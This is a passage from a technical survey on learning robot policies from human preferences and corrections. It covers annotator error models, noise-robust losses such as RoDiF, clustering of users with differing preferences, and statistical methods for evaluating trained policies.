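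With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the total-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although those trained with regret usually scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the answers specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without them. All the human answers came from one small grid, so the size of the difference may not carry over to robots.

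The main objection to regret is that it requires people to recognise the best possible behaviour, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that includes an estimate of future reward but drops some of regret's assumptions. A person might look at where a clip ends and guess what comes next without knowing the best action at every step.

How people judge may also depend on their instructions. Knox and colleagues suspect that the training people receive, or the interface they use, can lead them to judge either decisions or outcomes. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip, which is closer to judging by total reward.

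*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. The reward model then learns advantages, which are zero for the best action and negative for the others. An agent that maximises them still chooses the best action at every step. However, the learned scores may be shifted by an unknown constant, which can encourage the agent to finish too early or too late.

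The two assumptions lead to the same predictions if both clips start from the same position and run to the end of the task, and no randomness is involved. Comparing complete attempts from the same start therefore avoids much of the problem, although each answer takes longer.

### Simulated mistakes and label filters

Early simulated annotators always chose the clip with more reward. The B-Pref benchmark, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, gave them five more human habits:

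- **Stochastic:** choosing the better clip only with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives.
- **Myopic:** giving more weight to the end of a clip.
- **Mistake:** reversing a fixed share of answers.
- **Skip:** declining to answer when neither clip shows much of value.
- **Equal:** calling a tie when the rewards are close.

These cover near-ties and accidental errors well. The myopic annotator uses a slightly different rule from the one the learner assumes, but still judges by reward rather than regret. None of the five represents a group of people with different preferences.

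RIME, a 2024 method by Jie Cheng and colleagues, filters the answers before using them to train the reward model. It keeps answers that roughly agree with the model's prediction, reverses those that contradict it most strongly, and discards the rest. ROVED checks machine labels in a similar way, but sends the doubtful pairs to a more reliable source of answers.

Filtering goes further than assuming a constant error rate, and it is riskier when the reward model is wrong. If the reward model has wrongly learned that a robot's noise doesn't matter, the filter may discard an annotator's answers that favour a quieter robot, or reverse them so that the model trains on the opposite preference.

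### RoDiF's conservative loss

Vatsa and colleagues designed RoDiF to fine-tune diffusion policies directly on comparisons, some of which may be wrong. Each comparison has a margin $m_i$, as in ordinary DPO, which is positive if the policy in training ranks the two options in the recorded order. The method turns these margins into votes:

1. A policy gets one vote for every comparison it agrees with.
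2. With perfect labels, the right policy would get all $N$ votes. A single reversed label makes this impossible.
3. The user therefore chooses $\gamma$, an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels, and accepts any policy with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ votes.
4. To make training possible, a logistic function replaces each yes-or-no vote, and another replaces the cut-off:

$$\hat V_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i}},\qquad \mathcal L=\log\Big(1+e^{-\left(\sum_i\hat V_i-\nu(1-\gamma)N\right)}\Big)$$

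The constant $\nu$ is close to 1, and $N$ counts every step of every pair of trajectories. (The full formula also has a temperature, which the main experiments set to 1.)

For example, with 100 comparisons, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\nu=1$, the policy needs 70 votes. Training starts with every margin at zero, so each comparison contributes half a vote and the loss is about 20. When the total reaches 75 votes, the loss is below 0.01 and training almost stops, so the policy changes little to satisfy the remaining comparisons, some of which are probably wrong.

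RoDiF's loss also reduces the influence of individual labels that the policy strongly contradicts. If the policy gives a recorded preference a probability of 1%, ordinary DPO weights that label's gradient by 0.99, while RoDiF weights it by at most 0.01.

In a test with 20% wrong labels, RoDiF worked best when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or slightly higher. When $\gamma$ is 0.5 or above, the starting policy already has about enough votes to meet the threshold, so there is little left to learn from. The right policy should meet the threshold if $\gamma$ is high enough, but other policies may meet it too.

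#### Tests with reversed labels

All the mistakes in these tests were simulated. Vatsa and colleagues repeated their five manipulation tasks after reversing some of the labels at random. The table gives the share of runs that followed the preferred way of doing each task.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
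| Pushing blocks to targets | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

As more labels were reversed, ordinary DPO got worse, while RoDiF lost little performance in most tasks. In the obstacle task, SimPO's preferred share fell from 43% with correct labels to 9% with 20% of labels reversed. CPO's stayed at about 70%, which suggests that its cloning term protected it from bad labels.

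The test design makes reversed labels easier to tolerate than real annotators' mistakes. In the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues paired each of 20 preferred trajectories with each of 20 rejected ones, so even with 30% of labels reversed, a preferred trajectory wins about 14 of its 20 comparisons. Annotators who see each trajectory only once don't provide this redundancy, and they often err in the same direction.

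In the obstacle and pushing tasks, Vatsa and colleagues also set $\gamma$ according to the known share of reversed labels. In the other three tasks they kept it at 0.45 throughout, which is more realistic. With a real annotator, repeating questions could give a rough estimate of that share.

### Uneven demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be wrong or inconsistent, and ordinary behaviour cloning weights clumsy ones as heavily as good ones. Even one expert's performance varies a lot. The game tester who worked with Ibarz and colleagues scored between 35,155 and 99,320 in five episodes of Hero and between 17 and 79 in nine episodes of Breakout.

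In Li and colleagues' experiments, noisy corrections lowered the average success rate of cloned policies from 88% to 71%. Collecting more data may not make up for such errors, as Macuglia and colleagues showed in a grid world.

A program generated the noise in both experiments, whereas human errors tend to follow a pattern. Errors that differ from one operator to the next can partly cancel out, as they did for the chess model, but an operator who always slows down near the glass teaches the policy to do the same. Recording who gave each demonstration helps because researchers can then train a policy without one operator's data and see whether it improves.

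Inconsistent recording can do as much damage as a demonstrator's poor skill. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally blacked out the on-screen score in slightly different positions in the demonstrations and in the agent's own play. This mismatch reduced scores to zero in the games where the agent relied most on demonstrations. A robot could fail in a similar way if its camera moves after the demonstrations are recorded.

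Annotators can find the weaker demonstrations by comparing them with one another, as they do with the robot's attempts. Training can then give more weight to the better ones, as Lin and colleagues did with an expert's ratings of peeled fruit. But performance did not change when Ibarz and colleagues added comparisons between demonstration clips to the reward model's training data.

### When people want different things

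If half of a household wants the robot to lay the table quickly and the other half wants it to work slowly, their answers split evenly on every pair of clips that differ only in speed. A shared reward model trained on these answers gives speed no weight. A KL penalty then keeps the robot at the speed of its demonstrations, which may suit neither group.

If 70% of people prefer a fast robot and 30% prefer a slow one, the model learns to favour speed, and the minority get the opposite of what they asked for. Methods that correct for accidental wrong answers can make this worse. A majority vote removes the minority's answers, and RoDiF with $\gamma=0.3$ can reach its threshold without satisfying any of the minority's preferences.

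When people want different things, their conflicting answers can resemble noise. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly uses simulated answers but also tests its methods on crowd-sourced ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's answers may mix several preferences, which methods designed for a single annotator might not capture well.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) measures how consistently each person answers a repeated question, to separate mistakes from real differences in preference. If two people have the same wishes and each has a 5% chance of error, they would agree on 90.5% of clear-cut pairs, and each would repeat their own earlier answer equally often. If each person repeats 90% of their answers but the two agree on only 70%, they probably want different things. Comparisons on named axes, such as speed and noise, can then show where they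 differ.

When only a few people give feedback, the learner can keep their answers separate. Adikari and colleagues train one reward model for each teacher, then a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. Each person can choose a policy from the set, so they don't all have to accept one compromise. The method also suits teachers with different expertise, such as an operator who judges whether the robot placed an object correctly and a specialist who judges whether its grip was safe.

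#### Grouping users with PREC

Separate models are less practical for hundreds of users who each provide a few labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also point out that someone may have to validate every policy before people can use it. In the United States, for example, medical exoskeletons require software validation and clinical evaluation. Their method, preference-based reward clustering (PREC), therefore sorts users into a small number of groups and trains one policy for each:

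1. An encoder network learns from all users' trajectories to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It doesn't use the labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
2. Each user labels a different set of clips as good or bad.
3. The deployer chooses the number of groups, $K$, and each group gets its own small reward network on top of the shared encoder.
4. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward best predicts that user's labels.
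5. Each group's reward network trains mainly on its own members' labels. Other users' labels get a small weight, called a leak, which keeps a group with few members from overfitting.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat, and then each group's reward trains a policy on recorded data.

Many labels together can identify a user's group even when each one is unreliable. Suppose a user's labels typically have a probability of 80% under one group's reward and 70% under another's. A set of 50 labels is then about 800 times more likely under the first group's reward.

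Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots, with 30 scripted users for each. The users weighted three qualities differently, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait, and each labelled 50 or 100 clips. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 (maximum 1) on a standard measure of how well the groups matched the users' true preferences. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities. With two groups, the gap was small (0.64 against 0.62).

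The researchers then measured how well the resulting policies served the users, using average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality. With accurate labels, PREC with three or five groups did better on all three measures than a shared reward or a separate model for each user. The shared reward suffered from conflicting labels, and the separate models had too little data. This pattern largely held when B-Pref's five kinds of error altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

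In some environments, the encoder and the leak mattered most for the least satisfied users. On the Walker2d robot, removing both lowered average satisfaction from 0.58 to 0.48 across all users and from 0.48 to 0.19 among the least satisfied 30%. On HalfCheetah, the drops were only about 0.01 and 0.02.

The labels in these experiments came from scripted users, who all judged clips by the same three qualities. Real users may care about qualities that others ignore, and they may not fall into clear groups. A deployer could test whether grouping helps by holding back some of each user's labels and comparing how well the group rewards and a single shared reward predict them. If the group rewards don't predict them better, the extra policies aren't worth validating.

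## Testing whether the policy does what people prefer

Predicting labels that the learner hasn't seen tests a reward model, but not the policy trained on it. Anyone judging a finished policy has three separate questions to answer:

- Does the reward model predict new comparisons?
- Does the policy complete the task?
- Do people prefer its behaviour to the starting policy's?

### Good predictions, bad behaviour

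Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded attempts at laying a fork. It ranks 990 of them correctly but badly overrates ten in which the arm drags the fork across the tablecloth. A random pair includes one of those ten only 2% of the time, so the model predicts about 98% of new comparisons correctly. The dragging attempts score highest, so a policy trained to maximise the score will still learn to drag the fork, and people will prefer the starting policy to the trained one.

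Hirota and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two simulated environments. With more comparisons, their reward model's predictions for unseen trajectories kept improving, but the trajectory it ranked highest got worse by the true reward. This can happen because prediction tests average over many ordinary pairs, while policy training searches for the trajectories with the highest predicted reward.

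A learned reward that matches the true reward only moderately well can also be good enough to train a policy. In a simulated drawer-closing task, Adikari and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.52 between learned and true rewards, compared with 0.95 for a hopping robot. Their drawer-closing policies still came closer than any other method's to the success rate of policies trained on the true reward.

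A policy can also score well on task success while doing things people dislike. When Torne and colleagues trained table-setting policies on success labels alone, the robot learned where to put each item but often dropped the plates. A test that checked only the final positions would not detect the drops.

### How certain is a success rate?

In the connector experiments, Tang and colleagues counted 181 successes in 200 trials with PreferenceFlow, which guides a frozen policy, and 138 without the guidance. The usual 95% interval for the difference between two success rates is

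$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials. The gain is 21.5 percentage points, plus or minus about 8, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Cloning the operator's takeovers produced 169 successes. PreferenceFlow's success rate was 6 percentage points higher, plus or minus about 6.5, so the pooled trials don't show which method is better. PreferenceFlow led on all four tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still lead on all four about one time in eight. Detecting a true six-point gap 80% of the time would take roughly 475 trials per method.

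These intervals cover only chance variation within the trials. Another operator's takeovers, or a second training run on the same takeovers, could produce a better or worse policy. Trials can also be less independent than the formula assumes. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes. For example, a camera that slips partway through testing affects every later trial. Alternating the policies in random order keeps the affected trials from all falling on one policy.

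#### Twenty trials per method

The formula above fails for small samples. After 20 successes in 20 trials it gives a margin of zero, although a policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of such a run. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for experiments with ten trials, avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

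The table applies it to a policy that succeeded in 70% of its trials. The last column gives the approximate margin on the difference between two such policies.

| Trials per policy | 95% interval for one policy | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% | ±40 points |
| 20 | 48% to 85% | ±28 points |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | ±18 points |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | ±13 points |
| 200 | 63% to 76% | ±9 points |

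Torne and colleagues ran 20 trials per method. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) led by 25 points at folding shorts, which is within the 95% margin of error of 30 points, and by 60 points on toast, where the margin is 24. They report FPL's success rate on shorts as "0.55 ± 0.11", but the 0.11 is a standard error. The 95% interval is nearly twice as wide, from 34% to 74%.

*Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Few laboratories can run that many on a real robot, so it helps to learn more from each trial. A robot that places four of five items correctly has done better than one that places none, but a success rate counts both as failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies on partial credit or continuous scores and reports up to 70% less testing than standard methods with a fixed number of trials. The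 survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one performance gap that took 80 trials to establish with success-or-failure scoring and 18 with a continuous score.

Part of the saving comes from stopping as soon as the answer is clear, which requires a test designed for early stopping. Someone who checks an ordinary test at the 5% significance level five times during an experiment, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference about 14% of the time.

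### Giving the baseline the same human time

A preference method often gets more robot attempts, data or human attention than the baseline it beats. In a fair test, both methods start from the same demonstrations and use the same amount of human time. Giving both methods the same number of labels can be misleading, because some labels take longer than others.

In the toast experiment, collecting FPL's answers took about as long as 800 overall comparisons would have, based on the annotators' measured speeds. The baseline matched on the number of pairs had only 295 comparisons, which took well under half as much human time. The baseline matched on the number of comparisons had 1,492, which took nearly twice as much. FPL beat both by a wide margin, so it would probably also have beaten a baseline given exactly equal time.

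Several other baselines help to locate the source of a gain:

- **Cloning the extra data.** If the method collects new attempts, the baseline should also train on the successful ones. If it collects takeovers, the baseline should clone them together with the original demonstrations.
- **More demonstrations.** The operator spends the same minutes demonstrating the task instead of comparing or correcting.
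- **Shuffled labels.** The method trains on the same pairs with the winners chosen at random. If the gain remains, it didn't come from people's answers.

Randomly reversing PreferenceFlow's labels lowered its success rate by 27 points, so the direction of the labels clearly mattered. The margin of error is 8 points, assuming 50 trials per task as in the main experiment. The success rate with reversed labels was also 5.5 points below the unguided policy's, but the margin on that difference is about 9 points, so it is only weak evidence that bad labels are worse than no guidance.

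Tuning can give a method another hidden advantage. Suppose a researcher tests five guidance strengths in 20 trials each, and all five have a true success rate of 80%. The best of the five will score about 90% on average. The chosen setting therefore needs fresh trials, and the baseline needs the same amount of tuning.

### Simulated annotators, authors and strangers

When researchers simulate the annotator, they know the true reward, so they can measure exactly how much of it a policy earns. They can also repeat an experiment hundreds of times and vary one kind of annotator mistake at a time. But a simulation can't show whether people can answer the questions, whether they judge by the programmed rule, or whether they like how the resulting policy behaves.

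*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on simulated and real people. A robot passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza and tries to learn the person's preferences, such as whether the cheese goes on before the sauce. It learns from what the person does with the ingredients and from two buttons that mark the robot's actions as acceptable or not.

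In 100 simulated sessions of ten pizzas, the average error in the learned preference weights was 0.15 when combining buttons with the person's actions, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. The advantage of combining them was highly significant. Candon and colleagues then recruited 21 people, 16 of them students, who made three pizzas each. The errors were 0.85 for the combination, 1.01 for buttons and 0.91 for actions, with no significant overall difference ($p=0.07$).

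The learned weights also predict what the robot would do next. With real people, 36% of those predicted actions conflicted with the person's preferences when the robot used both sources, compared with 33% when it used the person's actions alone. The gain was clear in simulation but tentative with real people. The simulated person judged every robot action correctly, while real participants chose when to press the buttons and got occasional reminders. The real sessions were also shorter, so any difference was harder to detect.

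#### When the authors answer the questions

Researchers often give the feedback themselves. Adikari and colleagues did this when they tested LEMUR, their method for learning from several teachers. One author favoured fast running, and another favoured calm, low-effort movement. The resulting gaits looked different in the expected ways.

The paper acknowledges that this experiment shows the method can work with human answers, but not how well it would work with non-experts. An author answering the queries knows what the reward model can represent and is unlikely to change goals halfway through. The paper also only describes the resulting gaits. Independent viewers could have watched them, without knowing which teacher's answers produced each one, and judged which gait each teacher would prefer.

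#### What outside participants have judged

Hirota and colleagues recruited ten people to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each person gave 20 answers as comparisons and 20 as phrases such as "move faster". Half the group started with comparisons and half with phrases. After every five answers, they gave a rating from 1 to 5 to the trajectory that the reward model scored highest.

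Ratings across the session were significantly higher with phrases than with comparisons ($p<0.05$). Nine people were satisfied with the time efficiency of phrases and one with that of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found phrases convenient. The benefit of choosing trajectories actively is less certain, because another study with ten people found no significant effect on these ratings ($p<0.33$). In these studies the arm chose from 32 recorded trajectories, so participants were judging the learned reward rather than a newly trained policy.

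*MILE* (2025) comes closer to testing a finished policy. Ten participants watched a real robot, took over during five attempts and then rated a policy fine-tuned on their corrections. Most rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. Some may have rated it generously because they knew the robot had just learned from them.

Other studies ask outsiders to judge something other than the policy's behaviour. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 non-experts rated two ways of giving corrections, but the fine-tuned policy they used had learned from expert data. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), participants rated the rules a language model had inferred from their wishes, but the robot didn't carry out those rules during the study. Such studies can show that an interface is pleasant or an explanation makes sense, but they don't test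 the resulting behaviour.

The most direct test is a blind choice between the starting policy and the new one. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, which it uses for simulated robots. Participants watch two policies side by side, briefly describe what each robot did, and pick the better one or call a tie. The first ten pairs have known answers, and only people who get at least eight right continue. Someone who picks a side at random has about a 5% chance of passing. These screening pairs should all have obvious answers, because otherwise they could exclude people whose preferences differ from the researchers'.

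### Checks during training

A policy can get worse long before the final test, so it is worth saving copies at regular intervals and checking them for three problems.

**Predicted reward can rise while success falls.** Ibarz and colleagues saw this when they trained new Atari agents on frozen reward models. Adikari and colleagues saw a similar decline with a method that learns rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed. On a simulated hopping robot, the method's true returns peaked midway through training and then fell steadily.

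Plotting predicted reward beside task success shows any gap between them. But on a real robot, a drop from 16 successes in 20 trials to 12 could easily be chance, so partial-progress scores are more useful. Annotators can also compare clips of the latest policy with clips of an earlier one. If the reward model predicts that the latest policy will win 90% of the time and annotators choose it only half the time, the reward model needs to be updated with new comparisons before policy training continues.

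**Behaviour becomes less varied.** A higher success rate can hide a loss of variety, as Torne and colleagues' simulated peg task shows. The goal was to put a nut on the right peg. The policy cloned from all the demonstrations did so in 73% of attempts and put the nut on the left peg in the other 27%. Adding only the successful new attempts raised the success rate to 92%, which counted as an improvement. But the policy no longer put the nut on the left peg at all, so a user who later wanted that would need a new policy. Successful placements on the right peg also took longer, about 406 steps instead of 348.

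Plots of sampled action chunks can catch the loss early, as long as the observations stay the same throughout training.

**The robot gets worse at tasks it had mastered.** Tang and colleagues note that updating a whole pretrained policy can damage its existing abilities. Testing every saved copy of the policy on a fixed set of old tasks can reveal this, but small losses take many trials to detect, about 140 per policy for a fall in success rate from 95% to 85%. A simulator can provide those trials if its results track the real robot's. A few trials on the real robot can then check the tasks that look worse in simulation.

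### Before accepting a finished policy

Someone who has to decide whether to use a new policy can work through these steps:

1. **Set the rules before testing.** Write down what counts as success, which failures are unacceptable, how many trials to run and the smallest improvement that would justify the change.

2. **Freeze both policies and use new starting positions.** Nobody should have used these positions for training or tuning. Run the old and new policies from the same positions in random order, and hide their identities from the person scoring them.

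3. **Report the interval as well as the success rate.** A hundred trials per policy give a margin of about 13 points on the difference when both succeed around 70% of the time. Fewer trials can still reveal a large improvement.

4. **Count harmful failures separately.** If the robot breaks no glasses in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Decide whether that is acceptable where the robot will work.

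5. **Repeat the tasks that the old policy could already do.** Include any alternative routes or settings that users rely on.

6. **Ask people who will use the robot and didn't train it.** Show them complete attempts by both policies, including failures, without labels and with the sides shuffled. If 50 people each make one choice, at least 33 must choose the new policy before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Five answers each from ten people are weaker evidence, because one person's answers tend to agree.

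7. **Accept the policy only if it passes every test.** If people prefer it but it breaks more glasses, send it back for training. If the intervals are too wide to decide, keep the old policy and run more trials.
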